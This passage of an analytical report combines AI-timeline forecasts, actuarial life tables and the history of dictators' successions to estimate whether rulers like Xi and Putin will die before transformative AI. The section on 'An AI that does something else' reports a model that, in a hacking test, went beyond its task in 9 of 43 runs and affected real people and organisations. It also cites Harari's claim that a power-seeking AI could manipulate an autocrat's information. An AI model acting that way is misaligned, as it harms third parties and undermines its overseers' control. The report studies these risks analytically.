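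Other commentators fall in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. These commentators read the same report and each other's reactions to it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently.

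### The case for 2050

The longest timelines among the main forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of the panel run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

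The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including it, the chance of AGI is roughly 0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. It reaches an even chance only around 2057. (This treats the median answers to two questions as if one person had given them, so it is only approximate.)

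The experts expected AI to change society a great deal before then. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would match or exceed that of agriculture by 2040. AI could apparently transform a country's economy while still failing to meet some part of the AGI definition.

In the summer or early autumn of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, was September 2027 for "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the distribution for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. To count as general AI on Metaculus, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

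Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, which would be January 2030, oddly ten months before the median date for general AI. This may be because different people answered the questions, but some of them may also think that AI will outperform humans at almost everything else before it can assemble the model car.

| Who and when | Milestone | Forecast |
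|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | General AI, including assembling a model car | Median November 2030; middle half March 2028 to October 2036 |
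| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AGI (LEAP definition) | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, middle half 2039 to 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI (LEAP definition) | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

### Who has been right so far

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks you would have been fairly accurate if you had expected whatever company leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen.

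Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the LEAP panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

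The LEAP survey took place before that autumn, so its panellists would probably give earlier dates now. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 had already risen a little, by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters.

AI researchers were already underestimating progress before this. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by about 2027, but it could do so by 2023 or 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Their median forecast for "high-level machine intelligence" moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

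But the most bullish forecasters have also made mistakes. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Progress so far has fallen between the predictions of AI 2027 and those of the panel of experts, rather closer to AI 2027's.

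Forecasters also tend to follow the latest news. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that several prominent people moved their dates later during 2025, and that everyone who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The general AI question on Metaculus has been steadier. A February 2025 copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows a median of April 2030, and the median moved seven months later over the next year and a half, despite startling progress in AI.

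Todd's results show that the forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve, but most correctly expected no large effects on national output or employment by now. This suggests making LEAP's dates for capability much earlier, while being much more cautious about how soon institutions will depend on AI.

Metaculus's forecast for AI that can do nearly all office work is a reasonable compromise. It gives about a one-in-four chance by early 2028, an even chance by the end of 2030 and a three-in-four chance by the late 2030s. METR's report is a reason to expect such AI earlier, and LEAP is a reason to expect it later. There is also a real possibility that some gap in AI's abilities will last for decades.

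### What the forecasts leave out

None of these milestones measures whether an AI could run a dictatorship. An AI could meet all of them and still be unable to carry on a dead ruler's government, because nobody trusts it or because the army ignores it. It could also help the ruler's son a great deal long before it meets any of them.

**Helping a human heir** requires the least from AI, because existing models can search officers' messages and records cheaply. If a million soldiers and officials each write 5,000 words a day, a model would have five billion words to read. At an assumed price of 20 cents per million words, that would cost $1,000 a day, though collecting the messages would cost far more.

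Acting on the results is harder. If 5 officers out of 10,000 are plotting, and a system catches 4 of them but also flags 1% of the loyal ones, the heir receives a list of 104 names, 100 of them innocent. He could retire all of them, but that would give their friends a reason to plot. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, but it would still have trouble detecting a plotter who never writes anything down.

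Applying a dead ruler's testament takes the judgement of an experienced statesman. An AI that only just met the LEAP definition might lack that judgement, because the definition allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and deciding what Xi would have thought about an unforeseen crisis could easily be in that tenth. TED-AI should be capable enough, but it would be hard to check whether its answers were right.

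AI does best on tasks whose results people can easily check, such as software, which a programmer can test by running it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can complete software tasks of this kind that are about 20 times as long as those it can complete in METR's standard set. Working out what a dead ruler would have wanted is about as hard to check as a task can be, because the only person who could confirm the answer is gone.

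The ruler can test the model while he is alive. Suppose he does so for two years and it agrees with him 95% of the time. If it stays that accurate after his death and rules on 500 decrees and appointments a year, he would have rejected about 25 of its decisions each year, but nobody would know which ones. It would probably become less accurate as the questions drifted further from anything he had considered, and each faction would claim that he would never have made certain decisions.

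**Governing alone** takes something like TED-AI and physical force. TED-AI could plan an arrest, but to carry it out it would need either soldiers who obeyed it or enough robots and drones to replace them. Soldiers obey people who can promote or punish them, so at the start the AI would depend on commanders who agreed to take its orders, and any of them could stop obeying. Robots and drones would remove that dependence, but someone would have to build hundreds of thousands of them, and manufacturing is slower than software development.

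### An AI that does something else

All three uses also depend on the AI doing what its owner wants, even when nobody is watching. In summer 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published the results of a hacking test on Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The testers asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and gave it access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

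Nine in 43 is about one in five, which would be unacceptable in a civil servant. The testers had switched off the model's usual safeguards against hacking, so we can't infer from this rate how it behaves in ordinary office work. But a secret police force would also want those safeguards off, and it would give the model plenty of access to real networks.

Developers cannot yet rule out worse problems. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers tended to agree, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that they would detect a higher risk.

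Present models are fairly safe because their abilities are limited, but a ruler who wants a digital heir needs a very capable model. He would also have to judge its loyalty with fewer specialists than Anthropic has, and they might be afraid to report bad results to him.

In the 2024 book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that autocrats are especially vulnerable to an AI seeking power, because it would only have to manipulate one suspicious man, whereas in a democracy it would have to get past a legislature, courts and a free press. The Roman emperor Tiberius was vulnerable to a person in the same way. He withdrew to Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, to control most of what he heard from Rome.

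Tiberius did eventually have Sejanus executed, apparently after a relative got a warning through to him. A modern ruler with several rival sources of information might be able to do the same. Harari's argument also assumes an AI that wants power, and nobody has shown that any present system does. But the argument works almost as well if an ambitious chief of staff alters the AI's morning summaries for the president. Either way, the ruler has given someone else the means to decide what he knows, and his heir will have even less experience of noticing what has been left out.

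### China has the models and needs the chips

China is the only autocracy that makes AI models close to the best in the world. In the summer of 2026, its best models were about four months behind the leading American ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. Many of them have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers.

Four months is very little, but the true gap is larger, since leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and benchmarks mostly test well-defined tasks, at which AI is improving fastest. The gap could grow if AI is now speeding up research at the leading companies, but China could close it by theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and maybe the model itself.

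A stolen model still needs computers to run on. The best AI chips come from the American company Nvidia, and the United States restricts their sale to China. Chinese companies got around this by renting computing power in other countries, so on 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with a lot of computing power. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of press reports, reported that Nvidia then stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The next day, it covered a Bloomberg report that restricted chips had turned up in at least two data centres in China.

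The controls are likely to slow the training of new Chinese models more than the state's use of them. Training a leading model and serving it to hundreds of millions of customers takes enormous numbers of chips. Using AI to monitor generals' mail takes far fewer, and the Communist Party can give its security services first access to them. A shortage would matter much more if AI had to do the work of millions of officials.

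### Russia, the Gulf and everyone else

Russia has its own models from the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex, but it has no industry comparable to China's to support them. Sanctions since 2022 have cut it off from the official supply of the best chips, though some arrive through other countries. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in Russia.

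Open weights make this less of a handicap. T-Bank, a large Russian online bank, built its T-Pro model on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Russia's security services could do the same with the latest Chinese model and run it in Moscow without sending any data abroad, though they might still worry about what its makers had hidden in it. Russia could therefore be less than a year behind China in the models it can use, as long as Chinese companies keep giving their best ones away. They might well stop doing so once a model is good enough to help run an army.

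The Gulf monarchies can afford AI chips and have been buying them. In November 2025 the US government authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top processors, which is plenty to run a government's AI. But it can attach conditions to the licences or refuse the next ones, and American companies are partners in many of the projects. Mohammed bin Salman may therefore get excellent AI early but be unable to count on it in a dispute with the United States.

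Poorer autocracies such as Cameroon, Uganda and Eritrea will have to rent their AI or use free models. They have done this with older technology. Uganda's police spent $126 million on a network of surveillance cameras from the Chinese company Huawei, a purchase that became public in 2019. A government that buys a whole system does not have to find its own engineers, and it could have the system running within a year or two of the seller's own country.

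Renting a system hosted abroad is risky during a succession, though. Suppose Museveni dies and both his son and a rival general claim the presidency. The host can decide which of them still has access. A foreign power would hardly need to send troops if it could cut off one side's access. A downloaded model avoids this, but whoever keeps it running in Kampala could also lock one of them out.

### How long until a state depends on it

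Most autocracies could get a model within a year or two of its invention, and China might need only months. The longer delay would come from connecting it to the state, testing it and persuading powerful people to obey it. The slow-diffusion argument implies that this would take decades, but a frightened ruler may be in more of a hurry, and very capable AI could do much of the installation itself.

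The ranges below are judgements built up from these stages. Each delay starts when AI that can do the job first exists anywhere.

| Use | AI it needs | Delay before a state can depend on it | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a human heir keep control | Present models, or slightly better ones | 1–5 years | 3 years |
| Applying a dead ruler's testament | Close to TED-AI | 4–13 years | 8 years |
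| Governing alone | TED-AI and a largely automated army and police | 7–20 years | 12 years |

The range for helping an heir includes up to a year to buy and install the system, one or two years to connect the records of rival agencies, and up to two years before anyone dares to retire a general on its advice. A state that already watches its officials closely, as China does, could be near the bottom of the range.

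A testament takes longer because it has to be tested. It might take up to a year to get a suitable model and one or two more to train it on the ruler's decisions. He would then want to spend two to five years comparing its answers with his own. The elite would need another one to five years to get used to obeying it, for a total of 4 to 13 years. A ruler could shorten the last stage by rehearsing his death. He could disappear for three months, let the model approve decrees, and see who ignored it. The example of Iran's unseen leader suggests that this is not absurd.

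Governing alone has the longest delay because replacing enough soldiers with machines takes years. The same two to five years of testing would come first, since only a reckless ruler would give an army to an untested AI. Building the machines might then take another five to fifteen years, for a total of seven to twenty. Many rulers would never agree to it, so the range applies only to those who do.

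The delay would probably be shorter if the AI arrived early. If TED-AI appears in 2027, it will be because AI became able to speed up its own development, and such an AI might also design robots and factories very quickly. A testament that would normally take eight years might then take four or five. If TED-AI arrives in the 2050s after slow and patchy progress, the delay could also be shorter, because governments will have had longer to get used to its weaker predecessors. Adoption would likely be slowest if TED-AI arrives somewhere between these dates, when the technology is suddenly good enough but the ministries, the generals and the ruler have had little time to learn to trust it.

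## Which successions fall before, during and after such AI

The year of a ruler's death and the year of AI's arrival each have a spread of possible dates. To combine them, take the chance that the AI arrives in a given year and multiply it by the chance that the ruler has died by then. Adding up the results for every year gives the chance that he dies first:

P(ruler dies before the AI arrives) = Σ a(y) × D(y)

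Here a(y) is the chance that the AI arrives in year y, and D(y) is the chance that the ruler has died by the end of that year. The formula assumes that the two dates are independent, and D(y) covers only natural death. Both simplifications are tested below. All the results are this reference's calculations, not forecasts by the people whose data they use.

"The AI" here means AI that can do nearly all office work, roughly what it would take to apply a dead ruler's testament.

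### Who would still be alive

The survival formula used earlier is an approximation, so a life table is better here. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the number of 100,000 newborn boys who would still be alive at each age if American death rates stayed at their 2024 levels. A man's chance of surviving to a later age is the number alive at that age divided by the number alive at his present age. Xi will be about 73 and a half at the end of 2026, an age that 67,239 of the boys would reach. At the end of 2032 he would be 79 and a half, which 53,792 would reach, so his chance of living until then is 53,792/67,239, or 80%.

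American men's death rates are a convenient proxy for those of autocrats. A 73-year-old American man has a 2.8% risk of dying within a year, close to the 2.7% that seemed most realistic for Xi after accounting for good doctors and a stressful job.

| Chance of being alive at the end of | 2027 | 2032 | 2039 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | 97% | 80% | 48% | 5% |
| Vladimir Putin | 97% | 79% | 45% | 4% |
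| Alexander Lukashenko | 97% | 82% | 52% | 7% |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan | 97% | 81% | 50% | 6% |
| Isaias Afwerki | 94% | 61% | 18% | Under 1% |
| Yoweri Museveni | 93% | 57% | 14% | Under 1% |
| Denis Sassou Nguesso | 93% | 54% | 12% | Under 1% |
| Teodoro Obiang | 91% | 48% | 8% | Under 1% |
| King Salman | 83% | 22% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Paul Biya | 77% | 13% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Mojtaba Khamenei | 99% | 94% | 83% | 56% |
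| Kim Jong Un | Over 99% | 98% | 94% | 82% |
| Mohammed bin Salman | Over 99% | 98% | 95% | 84% |

If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, about twelve of the thirteen rulers should live to see it. The expected number falls to between eight and nine if it arrives at the end of 2032, and to about five if it arrives at the end of 2039. There is about a four-in-five chance that all ten elderly rulers will be dead by the end of 2050, and most of the survivors will probably come from the three younger men.

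These numbers are based only on each man's age, a limitation that matters most for Biya. In August he came home after 73 days in Geneva, which his office had described as a "short private stay", according to allAfrica's *Cameroon's President Biya Home After 73-Day Absence, Amid Health Speculation* (2026). If he was there for medical treatment, 77% may be too high.

Xi's chance of survival falls below 50% in mid-2039, Putin's at the end of 2038, Museveni's in late 2033 and Biya's in mid-2029. Readers can compare these dates with any forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. If it arrived at the end of 2030, China would have about eight and a half years to start relying on it before Xi's chance of survival fell below 50%.

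### Three assumptions about arrival

Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, and the fast assumption uses the midpoint, 50%. They published no matching figures for later decades, so the rest of the curve is a judgement, guided by their August forecasts for an easier milestone called Automated Coder. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of reaching this milestone by April 2030, while Halstead gave the same chance by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. Even people who expect AI to advance quickly can therefore leave some chance that it takes decades longer, so the fast assumption includes a 5% chance that TED-AI comes after 2050.

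The slow assumption comes from the LEAP panel, whose experts saw a 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Adjusted for that, their dates imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The panel's earliest quartile is 2039, so the first two figures in the slow row below are interpolations.

The middle assumption roughly follows the Metaculus forecast, with an even chance in 2031 and a three-in-four chance by about the end of 2037.

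| Chance that the AI has arrived by the end of | 2027 | 2032 | 2039 | 2050 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| Middle | 25% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Slow | 2% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The slow assumption probably deserves the least weight. Todd found that experts and superforecasters had recently underestimated how fast AI's capabilities would improve, and the LEAP survey contains another example. The median expert thought that by the end of 2026 AI would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. But Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so the fast assumption is too fast if anyone does.

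### The sum for Xi

Within each period in the table, the chance of arrival spreads evenly over the years. It is therefore enough to multiply the chance for the whole period by Xi's average chance of having died by then. On the middle assumption, the sum is:

| Period | Chance the AI arrives | Chance Xi has died by then (average) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 2028–32 | 35% | 13% | 4.5% |
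| 2033–39 | 20% | 38% | 7.6% |
| 2040–50 | 10% | 79% | 7.9% |
| After 2050 or never | 10% | Nearly 100% | 10.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 30.7% |

Xi therefore has about a 31% chance of dying before the AI exists, and a 69% chance of living to see it.

More than half of the 31% comes from the last two rows, in which the AI takes until 2040 or longer, so the figure depends mainly on how likely AI progress is to stall for a decade or more. Forecasters argue a great deal about whether the AI will arrive in 2027 or 2029, but the difference matters little here because Xi's chance of dying between those dates is only about 6%.

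The same sum for five rulers gives these chances of dying first:

| Ruler | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi, 73 | 18% | 31% | 81% |
| Putin, 74 | 19% | 32% | 81% |
| Museveni, 82 | 29% | 45% | 89% |
| Biya, 93 | 52% | 69% | 96% |
| Mohammed bin Salman, 41 | 5% | 10% | 46% |

Xi and Putin have almost the same odds because they are less than a year apart in age. Even on the fast assumption, Biya is slightly more likely than not to die before the AI arrives. His chance of living to see it is that high only because the fast assumption gives the AI an even chance of arriving within about a year.

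Mohammed is only 41, but his figure on the slow assumption is still 46% because that assumption leaves a 40% chance that the AI arrives after 2065, when he would be 80, or not at all.

### When the state takes years to rely on it

A ruler who lives to see the AI may still die in the "during" period, before his government depends on it. A delay between the AI's arrival and that dependence moves cases from "after" to "during", but doesn't change the chance of leaving "before". In the calculation, a ruler counts as "after" if he is still alive five or ten years after the AI arrives.

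Each cell below gives the chance that the ruler dies in the "after" period for delays of zero, five and ten years, in that order.

| Ruler | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi | 82%, 64%, 43% | 69%, 52%, 33% | 19%, 12%, 6% |
| Putin | 81%, 63%, 41% | 68%, 50%, 30% | 19%, 11%, 6% |
| Museveni | 71%, 40%, 15% | 55%, 29%, 10% | 11%, 5%, 1% |
| Biya | 48%, 8%, under 1% | 31%, 5%, under 1% | 4%, 1%, under 1% |
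| Mohammed bin Salman | 95%, 93%, 90% | 90%, 88%, 84% | 54%, 49%, 43% |

On the middle assumption, about 3.1 of these five successions would fall "after" if states relied on the AI at once. A five-year delay in relying on it would move 0.9 of them to "during", and a ten-year delay would move 1.6. On the fast assumption, 3.8 would fall "after" without a delay, and the same delays would move 1.1 and 1.9 of them. On the slow assumption, the delays would have little effect because only 1.1 would fall "after" even without one.

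A delay can sharply change the result for a man in his eighties, such as Museveni. On the fast assumption, he has a 71% chance of living to see transformative AI but only a 15% chance of being alive ten years later.

States would probably come to rely on the AI sooner if it arrived early, so a five-year delay fits better with the fast assumption and a ten-year delay with the middle one. With those delays, Xi's chance of dying "after" is 64% under the fast assumption and 33% under the middle one.

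The three assumptions also need weights to give a single answer. With 30% on fast, 50% on middle and 20% on slow, and a five-year delay in each case, Xi has a 37% chance of dying before the AI exists, 16% during the transition and 47% after it. With a ten-year delay, the chance is about a third for each period. The weights are judgements, and someone who trusts LEAP more would get a higher chance of Xi dying before the AI exists.

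#### Helping an heir is different

If a state only wants AI to help a human heir keep control, the forecasts for powerful AI hardly matter. On the earlier estimate that this would take about three years, the "after" period could begin around the end of 2029. The chance of still being alive then is 91% for Xi, 90% for Putin, 79% for Museveni and 42% for Biya.

Most of these rulers could therefore leave their heirs this sort of help. But those percentages measure only whether the ruler lives long enough, not whether the system could hold the regime together after he dies.

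### What changes the answer

The next table starts from Putin's result on the middle assumption with a five-year delay and changes one thing at a time. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Change | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 18% | 50% |
| Fast forecast | 19% | 19% | 63% |
| Slow forecast | 81% | 7% | 11% |
| No delay | 32% | 0% | 68% |
| Ten-year delay | 32% | 38% | 30% |
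| Average Russian death rates | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| Other exits add 3.6% a year | 41% | 22% | 37% |
| AI halves death rates when it arrives | 32% | 10% | 58% |
| The AI arrives five years later everywhere | 50% | 19% | 30% |

The AI forecast makes by far the largest difference of any input, and it has also been changing fastest. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in early 2026. By August, Lifland and colleagues reported that it was November 2027. His median had moved by about two years in well under a year. Putin's risk of dying over a two-year period is roughly 6%.

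A single forecaster's range can also include both answers. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of Automated Coder by June 2027, when Xi turns 74, and a 10% chance of it arriving after October 2070, when Xi would be 117.

By comparison, medical assumptions matter little for Xi. If he has the death rate of an average Chinese man, his chance of dying before the AI arrives on the middle assumption is 33% instead of 31%. Using the average Russian man's death rate changes Putin's result more, because Russian men die much younger on average, but that rate probably doesn't apply to him.

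#### Coups and retirements

If Putin also faces a 3.6% annual risk of leaving power in some other way, as roughly estimated earlier, his chance of still ruling when Russia relies on the AI drops from 50% to 37%. Most of the cases that leave the "after" column move to "before".

Other exits matter even more for young rulers, who have decades in which to lose power. Nobody knows how high this risk is for Mohammed bin Salman, but an extra 3% a year would raise his chance of leaving before the AI arrives from 10% to 25% on the middle assumption, and from 46% to 68% on the slow one. He would then have a 32% chance of still ruling when slow AI arrived, even though he would probably be alive.

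A planned exit could matter more than any other factor for Xi. If he handed over power at the party congress in autumn 2032, the chance that he left before the AI existed would rise to about 45% on the middle assumption. With a five-year delay, nearly all the remaining 55% would fall in the "during" period, because China would not have had enough time to become dependent on the AI.

#### AI that keeps old men alive

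Transformative AI might also delay a succession by helping the ruler live longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers LEAP's tenth survey, from June and July 2026. The median expert expected American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow.

Much of the gain of sixteen extra years of life would come too late for Xi. If the gain built up steadily and death rates fell by the same proportion at every age, those rates would drop by about 2% a year, and his chance of being alive at the end of 2039 would rise from 48% to 53%.

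Life expectancy at birth is a poor measure of how long old men will live. It rose by 0.6 years in the United States between 2023 and 2024, but Arias and colleagues attribute 45% of the positive contribution to fewer deaths from accidental injuries, which would do little to extend the life of a 73-year-old president with bodyguards. However, many LEAP forecasters thought the gains would be uneven across incomes, and an autocrat would be among the first to benefit.

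A harsher test assumes that the AI halves a ruler's death rate from the year it arrives. Since the risk of death doubles about every 7.3 years of age, this is like making him 7.3 years younger. Most of the ten-year difference between LEAP's rapid and slow cases would then come several decades sooner, so this is close to the most a 74-year-old could hope for.

Even this would not change Putin's chance of dying "before", because the AI would not yet have discovered any medicine. It would mostly help rulers survive the transition. Putin's chance of dying "during" would fall from 18% to 10%, and "after" would rise from 50% to 58%. For Xi, on the fast assumption with a ten-year delay, "after" would rise from 43% to 59%, enough to reverse the answer.

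If weaker AI produced useful treatments some years before AI could do most office work, the "before" share would also fall. But new treatments need trials, and the first patients would be taking a risk. Even a ruler who has talked about living to 150 may hesitate to be one of them.

#### War and deliberate slowdowns

War could make a succession before transformative AI more likely, because it could both remove a ruler and slow AI development. A war over Taiwan, for instance, could stop production of most of the world's advanced chips. If transformative AI arrived five years later everywhere for any reason, including an agreement between AI companies to slow down, Putin's chance of dying before it arrived would rise from 32% to 50%.

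The link between the two effects hardly matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a war that sets AI back by five years, and that in such a war Putin has a 50% chance of losing power before the AI arrives. His overall chance of leaving before the AI arrives is then about 40%. If the setback and the loss of power were independent, with the same overall probabilities, it would be about 42%. The link slightly lowers the number because a ruler who has already fallen in the war can't also die in office during the extra years before the AI arrives.

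War could also speed up adoption. A government that is losing soldiers has more reason to automate its army, and it may tolerate mistakes it would not accept in peacetime. So even if war delays transformative AI worldwide, the states at war might adopt it sooner.

### Which answers hold and which reverse

Biya will very probably leave power before Cameroon relies on AI of this kind. If that reliance is delayed by five years or more, his chance of living to see it is at most 8% in the main calculation, and coups or illness would only lower that chance. If AI halved death rates, the chance would still be about one in five on the fast assumption.

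On the slow assumption, every ruler on the list who is over seventy has roughly an 80% chance or higher of dying before the AI exists. Neither the delay nor the possibility of a coup can change that conclusion, and medicine from the AI would arrive too late to change it.

Xi and Putin are also quite likely to live to see the AI if either the fast or the middle assumption is right. On the middle assumption, Putin has about a 59% chance of still being in power when it arrives, even after accounting for exits other than death. If Xi handed over power in 2032, he would still have a slightly better than even chance of being in power when the AI first appeared.

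It is much less certain that Xi will still be in power when his own state relies on the AI. Considering only natural death, he probably will be if the delay is less than about eight years on the fast assumption, or about five and a half on the middle one. The earlier estimate was that a state would take eight years to rely on a ruler's digital testament, or four to five if the AI arrives early. So Xi probably lives long enough on the fast assumption but not on the middle one. Putin's figures are slightly lower in both cases, and the risk of a coup or revolt lowers them further.

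## What rulers' deaths have done to their regimes

Rulers' deaths have seldom brought down their regimes, but they have often changed how those regimes govern. If AI kept a government going unchanged after its ruler died, the world would lose changes of this kind.

### Most regimes outlive their rulers

*When Dictators Die*, the main work behind the view that the order matters little, examines all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. Its two authors summarised the results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

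| Outcome | After a natural death in office | After any other exit |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in power the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in power five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the ruler left | 6% | 32% |
| If the regime fell, share replaced by a new autocracy | 70% | 54% |
| If the regime fell, share replaced by a democracy | 30% | 46% |

About ten of the 79 regimes fell within a year of their ruler's death, and about three of those were replaced by democracies. A ruler's death therefore led quickly to democracy about 4% of the time.

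An earlier article by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, also counts 79 deaths, but it gives the dates as 1946 to 2014 and the share of regimes that persisted as 92%, without specifying for how long. Their summary of the published study and a Michigan State University press release, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), both give an end date of 2012 and a share of 87%, so this report uses those figures.

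Uzbekistan is a typical case. Islam Karimov, who had ruled since independence, died in September 2016. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate was supposed to take over, but the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over instead. The political system was intact two months later.

The ruler's death brought down 22% of highly personalised regimes, against 6% of regimes with a strong party or another institution to manage the succession. These percentages are based on few cases. If the two groups make up the whole sample, about 35 of the rulers ran personalised regimes, and only about eight of those regimes fell.

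Guinea's regime was one of those that fell after the ruler died. Sékou Touré died in 1984 during heart surgery in Cleveland, and the army seized power before his colleagues had settled on a successor. It dissolved the ruling party and scrapped the constitution. The coup's leader, Lansana Conté, ruled until he too died in office in 2008, and the army seized power again within hours.

### Loyal elites explain part of the gap

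Regimes in the table fared far better after a ruler's death than after a coup or a revolt, but this may be partly because the two groups already differed before their rulers left. Rulers who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for the others. Their generals and ministers had also chosen not to overthrow them, whereas a ruler who falls to a coup has usually lost that loyalty beforehand.

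The definitions also explain part of the gap. The 43% survival rate after exits other than death is low partly because the study includes cases where the ruler and the regime fell together, such as when a crowd drives out both the president and his party.

Comparing the year after a ruler's death with an ordinary year is a better way to judge the death's effect. In the survival figures, about 13% of regimes fell in the first year. Of those that survived it, about 87% (76/87) were still in power four years later, so about 3.3% fell each year. As a rough estimate, a regime was therefore about four times as likely to fall in the first year as in each of the next four. A 13% risk is high for a single year. Frantz told VOA Learning English's *What Happens When a Dictator Dies?* that natural death in office was usually "a non-event", which is true compared with a revolution.

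If regimes normally collapse at a rate of 3.3% a year, one whose ruler stays alive has a 71% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 64% if he dies at the start. The effect of his death may be larger than this, because the 3.3% comes from the early years of new rulers, who are probably less secure than the men they replaced.

The selection problem matters less for predicting what happens after Xi or Putin dies. If either dies in office, it will be because his elite stayed loyal until then, so he will belong with the 79. The 22% for personalised regimes is a reasonable first guess for the risk of collapse in Russia. For China, the 6% may be too low, since Xi has weakened the party's rules for choosing a successor.

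### Growth changes after an autocrat dies

Even when a regime survives, its policies may change. The new ruler's effect is hard to isolate, because leaders often lose power during a slump, and growth might have recovered anyway. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying only leaders who died naturally or in accidents. The timing of these deaths is close to random, since a heart attack is no more likely in a recession than in a boom, and growth in the year before did not predict them.

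Jones and Olken had usable data on 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth varies a lot anyway, so they tested whether the changes were larger than usual. Their statistic, J, is the average squared change in growth divided by the squared change that ordinary variation would produce. If leaders don't affect growth, J should be about 1.

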